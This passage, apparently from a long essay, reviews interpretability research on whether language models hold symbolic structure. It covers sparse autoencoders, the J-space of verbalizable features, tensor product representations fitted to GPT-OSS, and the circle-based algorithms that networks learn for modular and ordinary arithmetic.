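Both dictionaries describe the same network, so their disagreement must come from the method. Cho and colleagues suspected the text used to train the dictionaries. For one model, the share was 13% with a set of instructions unlike anything the model had been trained on, and 29% with text the model had written itself. But for the five models in the table, self-written text was no better than ordinary web text, so training data is only part of the explanation.

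Hu and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are not a unique decomposition of a network's activity. They also report a 2026 finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that single entries change from run to run, but the subspaces they occupy, meaning the sets of states that groups of entries can jointly describe, are reproducible. NETtalk's stable groupings are a distant precedent. A defender of superposition can therefore say that autoencoders find the right regions but divide them somewhat arbitrarily. This concession matters because a rule must specify exactly where its terms apply. At 10% agreement, no single dictionary for LLaMA 8B can be treated as the vocabulary in which the model's knowledge is written.

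Some features do not correspond to a single direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. An autoencoder that gave each day a separate entry would lose their order, which the models use to work out which day comes two days after Saturday. Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic reported in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) that a Claude model tracks the length of a line of text along a curve that bends through about six dimensions. An autoencoder cuts this curve into a series of overlapping entries, which may explain some feature splitting. These results count against dictionaries that assign each feature one direction, but they do not rule out exact rules, since "turn by two-sevenths of a circle" is as precise as any if-then rule and people understand it.

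### Features that match but do nothing

An entry might point in the right direction but have no effect on what the network does. Bal tested for this in the toy network by removing each matching entry and checking whether the output changed. Two of the 22 matches had no effect in a well-trained autoencoder, compared with 17 of 22 in a badly trained one, even though some of those 17 matched the true direction almost perfectly. In the same audit of a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small, only seven of 83 concepts had matches, and one of those matches had no effect. A few entries were also the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

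Part of this failure comes from the scoring. Networks sometimes store two features as opposite directions along one line, and the usual score treats a direction and its opposite as the same. An entry that has learned one feature then gets credit for both, though it never fires for the second. Bal found that such an entry can't be used to detect the second feature, but pushing the activations along it could still control that feature precisely. Because the toy network is tiny and only seven matches came from GPT-2, these proportions may not carry over to large models.

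Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found a similar gap in four pairings of real language models and autoencoders. Researchers often select features by how closely their activity correlates with a behaviour. In one example, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a 34.9% probability as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature ranked first by such a score barely changed this probability, but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, so that feature had been making the answer less likely.

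Their remedy is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly. When they switched off single features, predictions from gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91 to 97% of cases. Predictions from correlations, made with a fitted linear formula, got it right in 17 to 35%. (A coin toss would do better, but the formula can also predict no change, for instance when a feature is active only on words the formula does not examine.) The poor results therefore concern how researchers choose features. Guo and colleagues show that some features have predictable effects and that researchers can find them.

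Predictable effects are still not enough to show that an entry corresponds to a concept. Ronge and colleagues require that the entry respond reliably to the concept in the input, and that changing the entry change the concept's role in the output. Anthropic had offered evidence of the second kind. When researchers raised a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its usual maximum, the model's advice on getting to the grocery store changed from walking to walking across the bridge. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic effects of this sort in Llama 3.1, but these depended on the layer, the strength of the change and the context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

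Their title mentions a feature for coffee that responds to coffins, presumably because the words begin with the same letters. This failure differs from the one in Smolensky's example because the entry named "coffee" responds to something unrelated to the drink. Anthropic's researchers had warned that some polysemanticity might go unnoticed in weak activations. One mislabelled entry does not settle whether the model has a constant direction for coffee, but it shows how easily a plausible name can be wrong.

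### What a language model can put into words

An autoencoder treats all features alike. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) instead picked out the features that the company's Claude models are ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to produce each word in its vocabulary, immediately or later in the text, and averaged this over a thousand texts. This gives one direction for each word. Typically only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a time. The researchers call the part of the activations that a few such directions can describe the J-space, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for a table of such effects. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

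Researchers could read the model's unspoken steps in the J-space. When the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The intervention succeeded on a term that anyone can understand, and that term is represented by a direction rather than a single unit.

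The J-space accounts for little of a concept's representation but has most of the influence on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activations for many concepts and split each record into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it, and replaced one part of its representation with the matching part of another concept's. Replacing the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. A description could therefore reproduce most of the variance in a network's activations and still miss the part that most affects the model's answers.

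Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the answers to the first two tasks, and the author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argue that a network cannot hold a belief that is present but plays no part in an action. This result bears on their argument because "Spanish" was active in all four tasks but affected the answers to only two.

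In a similar test, the model read lines of text with a fixed width. When it had to state a line's length, the number appeared in the J-space, and replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The swap made no difference when the model only had to continue the text and start a new line at the right place, and no number appeared in the J-space during that task. Suppressing the J-space reduced the model's performance on two-step questions to nearly zero, but barely affected its ability to classify the mood of a text or answer multiple-choice questions.

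Gurnee and colleagues relate these findings to theories of consciousness, particularly the theory that the brain broadcasts a small part of its activity to many specialised processes. Their results can also be interpreted as showing a division in the Claude models like the one Smolensky drew between the conscious rule interpreter and the intuitive processor, although this comparison is not one of their findings. The models use states that correspond to words for multi-step inference and reports, but write fluently largely without them. Smolensky also expected conceptual descriptions to work better for the conscious interpreter, and the swaps give their clearest results on multi-step inference and reports.

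The parallel has two weak points. Smolensky's interpreter follows stated rules, but the researchers have so far found only words in the J-space, and the step from "France" to "Paris" still happens in the weights. When they swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across sixteen kinds of question, the model gave the predicted answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. They think some failures occur because their method covers only concepts with a single-token name (a token is a word or piece of a word). They also concede that the method produces an unordered set of words and cannot show how "spider", "legs" and "eight" belong together.

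The other weak point is that what a model cannot report may still have a simple description. While the model decides where to end a line, the line's length does not appear in the J-space, but people easily understand the concept "46 characters", and researchers have found the curve along which the model represents the length. To support Smolensky's hypothesis, researchers would need to find something the model does intuitively that no such quantity, or short list of them, explains.

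## Do language models represent symbolic structure internally?

An unordered set of words, like the one Gurnee and colleagues read from the Claude models' activations, is the same for "cat chases dog" and "dog chases cat". A plain sum of concept patterns is also the same for both, because addition ignores order. A language model can distinguish the two sentences, so its activations must also record which animal is chasing the other. Cognitive scientists call the question of how a system records such roles the binding problem, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of John and Mary is a case of it.

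In 1990, Smolensky published a full account of a solution, the tensor product representation. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary networks, including large language models, develop something close to it without being designed to. Smolensky is one of the paper's four authors.

### Tensor product representations

A tensor product representation treats a structure as a set of fillers (its elements), each with a role (its position). In "cat chases dog", "cat" fills the subject role and "dog" the object role. The verb is the same in both sentences, so we can leave it out. Each filler and each role has a vector:

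cat = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0), object = (0, 1).

We bind a filler to a role by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. This operation, the tensor product (⊗), gives a matrix with one row for each number in the filler's vector and one column for each number in the role's vector. We add the matrices for all the pairings to get the code for the sentence. In the table, a slash separates the two rows of each matrix.

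| Sentence | Subject pairing | Object pairing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat chases dog | cat ⊗ subject = [1 0 / 0 0] | dog ⊗ object = [0 0 / 0 1] | [1 0 / 0 1] |
| dog chases cat | dog ⊗ subject = [0 0 / 1 0] | cat ⊗ object = [0 1 / 0 0] | [0 1 / 1 0] |

The two sentences now have different codes, whereas adding only the animals' vectors would give (1, 1) for both. To find the subject, we multiply the matrix by the subject vector, which here picks out the first column. The result is (1, 0), or "cat", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "dog", for the second.

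Reading back is this simple because the two role vectors are perpendicular. If the object vector were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the code for "cat chases dog" would be [1 0 / 0.6 0.8], and multiplying it by the subject vector would give (1, 0.6), which is "cat" with some "dog" mixed in. Multiplying the code by (1, −0.75) would still give exactly (1, 0), because that vector's dot product is 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Such a vector exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Three role vectors in two dimensions can't be linearly independent, so reading back is no longer guaranteed to be exact, although it can still be accurate in practice.

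A network's state is a list of numbers of a fixed length, not a matrix, so McCoy and colleagues add one more step:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where E is the network's vector, the f's and r's are the vectors for fillers and roles, W is a table of weights and b is a constant. W can stretch and rotate the code so that every number in E depends on every word, and nobody could see the structure by looking at the numbers. But the structure is still there. Changing the subject from "cat" to "dog" always shifts E by the same amount, whatever the object is.

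The equation is a demanding condition because it requires "cat as subject" to contribute the same vector to every sentence. In Smolensky's 1988 example, the pattern for coffee changed with its surroundings. A network that fits the equation well is therefore closer to a conventional symbol system than the networks Smolensky described then.

### DISCOVER

McCoy and colleagues use a procedure called DISCOVER to test whether a network's vectors have this form. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) introduced it and applied it to recurrent networks. DISCOVER has four steps.

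1. Guess which fillers and roles the network encodes.
2. Adjust the f's, the r's, W and b until the equation's vectors are as close as possible to the network's.
3. Feed the equation's vector into the rest of the network in place of the network's own.
4. Count how often the network still produces the right output.

In the 1990s, researchers measured fidelity by comparing the outputs of two separate systems. Here, the equation replaces part of the network's computation, and the rest of the network must use the equation's output.

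McCoy and colleagues first tested recurrent networks that reverse lists of one to six letters. Each network's encoder turns the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and its decoder writes the reversed list from that vector. They trained ten copies, all of which reversed every new list correctly, and then tried five guesses about the roles.

| Role scheme | Roles of Q, M and Z in the list Q M Z | Number of roles | Result for list reversal |
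|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 6 | poor |
| From the right | 3rd from last, 2nd from last, last | 6 | nearly as good as both ends |
| Both ends | the two positions combined | 21 | at least 99.98% correct in all ten copies |
| Neighbours | start_M, Q_Z, M_end | 729 | worse than both ends |
| No order | the same role for all | 1 | poor |

The scheme based on neighbours, which resembles the coding in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, did worse than "both ends" despite having 35 times as many roles, so having many adjustable parameters is not enough for a good fit. It makes sense that counting positions from the right works for reversal, since the last letter has to come out first.

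McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other designs, including the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and with two other tasks. In all twelve combinations, "both ends" was right at least 97% of the time on average. The results differed for networks that sorted letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. The scheme with no order did fairly well, but the best scheme for the ordinary Transformer was right only 87% of the time. So the procedure can fail, and which scheme succeeds depends on what the task requires.

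### Full stops in seven language models

Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token, rather than a single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop, because only then has the model processed the whole sentence. They trained a separate network, the reader, to rebuild the sentence from that vector, and then gave it the equation's vectors instead.

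The seven models range from GPT-2 XL to Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reader made no mistakes with either kind of vector, provided the equation used the roles of subject, verb and object. For lists of three to five nouns, the equation's vectors worked about as well as the real ones.

McCoy and colleagues used sentences with more varied grammar, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", to compare two kinds of role, a word's position in the string (counted from both ends) and its grammatical position. String positions fitted much better, even when the researchers trained new readers to write out the sentence's grammatical tree. The full stop therefore seems to encode mainly word order rather than the structure linguists would assign.

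At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the reader rebuilt 71% of these sentences perfectly from the real vectors and 96% from the equation's vectors. This is odd because the reader had trained only on real vectors.

### Substituting and editing inside GPT-OSS

The reader shows what information the full stop contains, but the language model might not use it. To test this, McCoy and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS's own vectors with the equation's while the model worked on six tasks: short arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, syllogisms, predicting the output of a few lines of code, and rewriting sentences as passives, as questions or in the present tense. They did this at all 25 layers for every token that varied from problem to problem, and let the model write its answer.

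The scheme that worked best assumes that each token's vector encodes that token and all the earlier ones. Each role combines the position of the encoded token with the position of the token whose vector encodes it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as recorded at the verb". The positions are specific to the task, and for arithmetic they include "second digit, negated, in an expression that so far contains +". With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task, with the largest gap on arithmetic.

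If the vectors are sums of pairings, it should also be possible to change one pairing without changing the rest. For the equation −2 + 3 × −4, the experimenters subtracted the vector for 3 in its role and added the vector for 8 in the same role, which should change GPT-OSS's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. They also edited the vectors to move "polite" from object to subject in "The economists stopped the polite tourists". The model was then supposed to continue as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective like this worked in 98% of cases, and moving a prepositional phrase worked in 89%. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

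These edits might have changed only a word's place in the string. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of sentences such as these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Moving "popular" to "librarian" takes it from fifth to eighth place in both sentences, but changes the grammar differently in each. If the model tracked only word positions, the edit made for one sentence would work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. With relative clauses ("who the professor stops"), the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time. So GPT-OSS represents grammatical position, but not always separately from word order.

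### Pairings the equation had not seen

None of this rules out a cruder code in which the network stores "cat as subject" and "cat as object" as two unrelated vectors. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized that kind of code. In the small worked example with cat and dog, each cell of the matrix stands for just one pairing. An equation with enough dimensions can reproduce such a code perfectly, and editing would also work, since one stored vector can replace another even if the two are unrelated.

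McCoy and colleagues tested for this by withholding some pairings of letter and place when they fitted the equation. For example, the fitting data included C in other places and other letters in third place, but never C in third place. The equation can be extended to the missing pairing if the network builds its code from one part for C and another for third place. If the network instead stores every pairing separately, the fitting data contain no information about the missing one. The best available strategy is then to put the familiar letters in their places and distribute the others at random, which is right one time in n! for n unfamiliar pairings, or one time in six for three.

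They first tried the test on two artificial networks whose codes they had chosen. The equation fitted both networks on familiar pairings. On unfamiliar pairings, it succeeded with the network built from tensor products but failed completely with the one that had a random vector for each pairing. A good fit on familiar pairings, such as the substitution results for GPT-OSS, is therefore weak evidence of binding.

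Almost all the trained networks passed, including the seven language models and GPT-OSS on five of its six tasks. Success often depended on a penalty for using more dimensions than the equation needs. In the trials used to set the penalty's strength, accuracy on full stops with five unfamiliar pairings was 0% without it and 86 to 90% with it. Guessing would give less than 1%. The penalty is a reasonable precaution because an equation with spare dimensions can learn each pairing separately even when the network does not.

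Arithmetic was the exception. In the corresponding trials with two unfamiliar pairings, accuracy rose from 8% to only 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-OSS may store digits and positions together, which would be feasible with so few digits. Or the equation may have been fitted to too little data, because the experimenters withheld three digits from each position. In either case, the evidence for systematic binding is weakest in arithmetic, the task that most resembles textbook symbol manipulation.

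The test also leaves open Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why a mind that can think one of the two thoughts about John and Mary can also think the other, because the network had already seen the pairings that were new to the equation. Addressing that question requires withholding pairings from the network itself, as Najoung Kim and Linzen did in 2020. Networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic codes only for combinations in their training data. Such a network would have structured representations but lack the ability to handle new combinations, which the structure was meant to explain.

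### Do the results support limitivism?

McCoy and colleagues interpret their results as support for limitivism. Edits to GPT-OSS usually worked, so the model's behaviour depends on something like the symbols they identified. But the edits failed about a tenth of the time, so the model does not treat those symbols exactly as a symbol system would. They put more weight on the reader's scores of 71% and 96%. They argue that the reader must have found the symbolic pattern in the real vectors, since it learned from them, and that it did better with the equation's vectors because these contain the same pattern without the real vectors' imperfections.

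An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the reader recognises "spy" as the subject when some quantity exceeds 0.7. In real vectors the quantity averages 1.0 but varies between 0.6 and 1.4 depending on the rest of the sentence, so the reader sometimes misses the word. The equation always gives 1.0, so the reader recognises the word every time.

However, fitting an equation in this way averages out variation whatever its source. The equation also receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore a word that the model's own vector barely encodes. The same sentence produces the same vector each time, so the variation is not random. It may carry information that the language model uses but the reader does not need, such as what the sentence implies or what is likely to come next. The comparison is good evidence that the reader relies on a pattern like the equation's,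 but weaker evidence that the language model represents exact symbols with some error.

A more direct test is whether cleaner vectors help the language model itself. GPT-OSS solves only 76% of the syllogisms, but substituting the equation's vectors for its own changed its accuracy by less than 2.36 points. Its mistakes are therefore unlikely to come mainly from representing the premises imprecisely, and may instead arise when it draws the conclusion.

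The failed edits are open to other interpretations too. An implementationalist can say that the guessed roles were wrong and predict that the right ones would make every edit work. McCoy and colleagues also decline to say which limit they have in mind. They mention unlimited training, network size and numerical precision, among others, and each would give a different prediction. If the limit is network size, for instance, the gap between real and idealised vectors should be smaller in Gemma 3 than in GPT-2 XL, other things being equal.

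### What the equation leaves out

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, measured how much of the variance in the vectors such equations explain. All their sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", with only the subject, verb and object changing. The equations explained more than 90% of the variance in models designed to summarise a text as one vector, but in ordinary language models they could only be shown to explain at least 60%.

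The remainder is interesting because the sentences differ so little. The equation can in principle capture whatever a word contributes on its own in a given position, so unless the fit was poor, the remainder must come from interactions between the words. One would expect this from Smolensky's argument about nonlinear networks.

The variance that the equations miss sometimes has little effect on the output. In Zhang and McCoy's small networks for copying and reversing lists, the equations missed about 6% of the variance but gave the right output 99.97% of the time. In other cases, a small share of the variance can matter a great deal, as the J-space of the Claude models shows.

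The equation can also include information that the network doesn't encode. A scheme that encodes positions from both ends will fit a network that encodes them only from the left, because the extra information can go unused. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and did not try to find the smallest scheme that works. They also used the same roles at all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, although different layers probably encode different things. Their results show that a set of roles is sufficient, but not that the network uses exactly those roles.

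The experimenters chose the roles themselves, using their knowledge of arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They could do this because the inputs came from templates and, as they point out, a simple symbolic program could do every task perfectly. Smolensky's hypothesis was about intuitive processing, for which nobody has such a program. It is much less clear what the roles would be for a joke or a medical judgement. An earlier version of the method identified roles automatically for one artificial task, but the language-model experiments did not use that version.

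The equation is also long. For GPT-OSS, it turns a matrix of 5,000 numbers into a vector of 2,880, so W has 14.4 million entries at each layer. People can read the list of fillers and roles and the form of the equation, but not W.

### Evidence from other experiments

In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) read tensor-product information out of a model's vectors instead of reconstructing the vectors. They suggest that directions researchers had treated as separate may reflect a shared structure. A known weakness of this approach is that how easily information can be decoded may not show how a system combines words. In *Formal Properties of Language as Constraints on Neural Dynamics*, Murphy (2026) simulated several ways in which a brain might combine words, and the grouping of words was easiest to decode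 in those he had already ruled out on theoretical grounds.

DISCOVER describes the vectors but not how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) examines the process in the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. It studies attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, while the model works out abstract rules from examples.

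Suppose the rule is that the third word repeats the first, as in "lamp river lamp". Yang and colleagues found attention heads in the early layers that replace the words with variables, so that the example becomes A B A. Heads in the middle layers then predict that A comes after A B, and later heads look up which word A stands for in the current example. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by symbol processing, because the middle step does not depend on which words are involved.

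*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports how such mechanisms develop in networks trained from scratch on a similar task. The network's design did not determine whether they appeared. With a small vocabulary and few rules, the networks first relied on simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only with further training. This gives some support to a version of limitivism in which the limit is reached by training indefinitely, although the evidence comes from small networks and one kind of task.

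Some evidence of symbolic structure comes from arithmetic. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Chen and colleagues that found discrete states in language models' activations during multi-digit sums. Such states could exist even if the models do not bind digits to positions systematically.

A connectionist can accept much of this. The essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people learn symbol manipulation with effort, by internalising approximations of external systems such as programs, rather than being born with it. On this view, a network trained on code and arithmetic should contain approximate symbols, but finding them would not show that thought in general is symbolic. Griffiths and colleagues stress that language models learn from data that symbolic systems produced. The experiments on grammar are harder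 to explain this way, since nobody learns a first language from explicit rules, but those experiments also used sentences from templates.

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Marcus points instead to what networks fail to do. He cites a study in which robot-control models built on language models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces one at a time. The best of these models solved the three-piece version 34% of the time, compared with 95% for a system that combined a network with a symbolic planner. On the four-piece version, which none of the systems had trained on, the combined system succeeded 78% of the time and the others never did. These failures suggest that the models had not learned a general procedure for the puzzle. They don't show how the models represented the pieces, because a network could encode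 every position correctly and still choose the wrong move.

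## Can a trained network's computation be written as an algorithm?

We can know what a network represents without knowing how it gets from an input to an answer. Researchers have worked out those steps most fully for small networks that learn modular addition. Their account is precise and thoroughly tested, but the procedure it describes differs from the one people use.

### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, numbers start again after reaching a limit, as they do on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by some number p. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes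 through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

From the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out that the network places the numbers on circles, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. On circle k, the number a has the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. Its middle layers combine the two inputs as in the school identity

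cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. Each candidate answer c then gets a score of

α₁ cos(2πk₁(a + b − c)/p) + α₂ cos(2πk₂(a + b − c)/p) + …,

with one term for each circle, where the α's are fixed strengths. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, and this is true only of the correct answer.

For example, suppose p = 5 and there is a single circle with k = 1 and a strength of 1. The sum 3 + 4 is 7, which is 2 modulo 5. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.309, and 0 and 4 score −0.809. With p = 113, one such circle would barely separate the candidates, because the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998. The network uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the circle with k = 52, consecutive numbers are 166° apart. If all five circles had a strength of 1, the correct answer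 would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing all the others made it slightly better. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units' activations with the expressions, the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3% and its accuracy did not change.

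The formula is an approximation: it misses 5% of the variance, and 79 units do not fit the pattern well. But replacing the network's own scores with the formula's cut the loss to about a fifth of its original value. Unlike in McCoy and colleagues' experiment with a separate reader, the formula improves the network's own answers, so most of what it leaves out is probably noise.

A person doing this sum would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. No step in the network corresponds to that subtraction. The formula's terms are angles and waves. They have short definitions in terms of the inputs, so they would pass the test suggested earlier for admitting new terms to a conceptual description, but people don't consciously use them to add. The formula is a nearly complete and precise description, but it belongs neither to Smolensky's conceptual level nor to the level of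 single units and weights.

Between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass of training, the network was switching from memorised answers to the circles, although its performance on the training pairs hardly changed. Nanda and colleagues found evidence of the switch by removing the five frequencies from the scores, which harmed performance on those pairs more and more as training went on. Rules extracted from the network's answers to the training pairs would have had the same fidelity before and after the switch, so those answers reveal little about its method. The sudden improvement on new pairs came later, when training removed what was left of the memorised solution.

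### Two methods for the same sum

Other networks solve the problem differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the method above the Clock and found a second one, the Pizza, in networks that give both inputs equal attention. A Pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it then averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and for all pairs with the same answer the midpoints lie on one line through the centre. The network works out which line it is, much as one might tell which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni lies on. The score for one circle becomes

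|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The new first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. The table gives the scores for two sums whose answer is 2 when p = 5 and k = 1.

| Candidate answer | Clock, either sum | Pizza, 3 + 4 | Pizza, 0 + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.309 | 0.250 | 0.095 |
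| 0 or 4 | −0.809 | −0.655 | −0.250 |

Both methods choose 2 in both cases, but the Pizza does so by a much smaller margin for 0 + 2. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on a − b to tell the networks apart. When they kept a single circle in one network with p = 59, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with only that circle and 91% with three circles, because pairs that lie nearly opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

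A partial fit can mislead. The Clock formula accounts for 75% of the variance in a network that does not use the Clock, and someone who had never thought of the Pizza might have taken the rest for noise. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that use neither method and arrange the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. Small changes to a network's design could switch it from one method to another. The rule "add and take the remainder" describes the answers all these networks give, but not how any of them computes those answers.

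Whether the solutions that networks learn for modular addition count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they share one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. Hu and colleagues cite studies of language models in which the algorithm similarly stayed much the same during training and across model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a network that generates images.

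*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained on modular multiplication add on a circle, as networks trained on modular addition do, but the numbers they add are exponents. When p = 5, only remainders after division by 5 matter, so 1, 2, 4 and 3 can be written as 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. The powers repeat every four steps, so 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, and the answer is 2. Earlier researchers had broken the networks' activations down into the waves that suit addition, found a jumble of all frequencies, and concluded that the method was less interpretable. If the numbers are first ordered by exponent, only a few frequencies appear. A computation can therefore seem to have no compact description because the analyst has chosen the wrong terms.

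### How language models add

These small networks learned only one kind of arithmetic. Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that they have neither learned a general procedure nor memorised the answers. They studied four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights on problems the models got right, such as 226 − 68. In the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, they first located the attention heads and layers that matter for arithmetic. When they replaced the activations of everything else with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the correct answer.

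Nikankin and colleagues then looked at single hidden units in the later layers. About 200 units per layer were enough to produce correct answers, and many of them responded to patterns that people can name. One unit is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If a second unit raised the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers between 140 and 165, no single unit would pick out 158 as the answer to 226 − 68, but it would be the only number whose score all three raised. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". They counted a unit as a heuristic if the problems that activated it overlapped sufficiently with those that fitted a pattern, and 91% of the most important units met this criterion.

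To test the account, they switched off all the units for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. Switching off units from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units from heuristics that did not apply. These experiments establish that the units matter for roughly the problems their labels predict. However, Hu and colleagues point out that such an effect can be consistent with several accounts of what a part does, and that other parts of a model sometimes compensate for the loss.

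The account is weaker at predicting mistakes. Problems the model got wrong had more matching heuristics, on average, than problems it got right, but those heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. One can measure this difference but cannot infer it from the rules alone.

The heuristics resemble Smolensky's soft constraints, since each adds a little evidence and none determines the answer alone. But he expected the units to lack simple meanings, and most of these units seem to have them. Nikankin and colleagues concede that they chose the types of pattern themselves, so the labels may reflect human ideas about numbers more than the distinctions the model uses.

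Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied addition in two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and a close relative of a third. In their account, a model represents a number by its position along a line and on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which together form a shape they call a helix. The numbers 7, 27 and 37, for example, share a position on the circle with period 10, so that circle records the last digit. To add a and b, the model builds a helix for each, combines them into a helix for a + b, and uses that to produce the answer.

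To test whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix, researchers ran it on one sum, inserted the representation of a number from a different sum, and measured how much the score of the second sum's answer rose. At the most effective layer, the model's own vector raised the score by 8.34, a vector built from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, and one built from the same number of purely statistical components raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than the statistical components on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model records about numbers.

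Other parts of the account are less exact. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important hidden units with sums of waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance. They showed that certain layers receive the helices for a and b and produce the one for a + b, but they could not isolate the trigonometric step in between that performs the addition. They also found the helix for a + b mattered less in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

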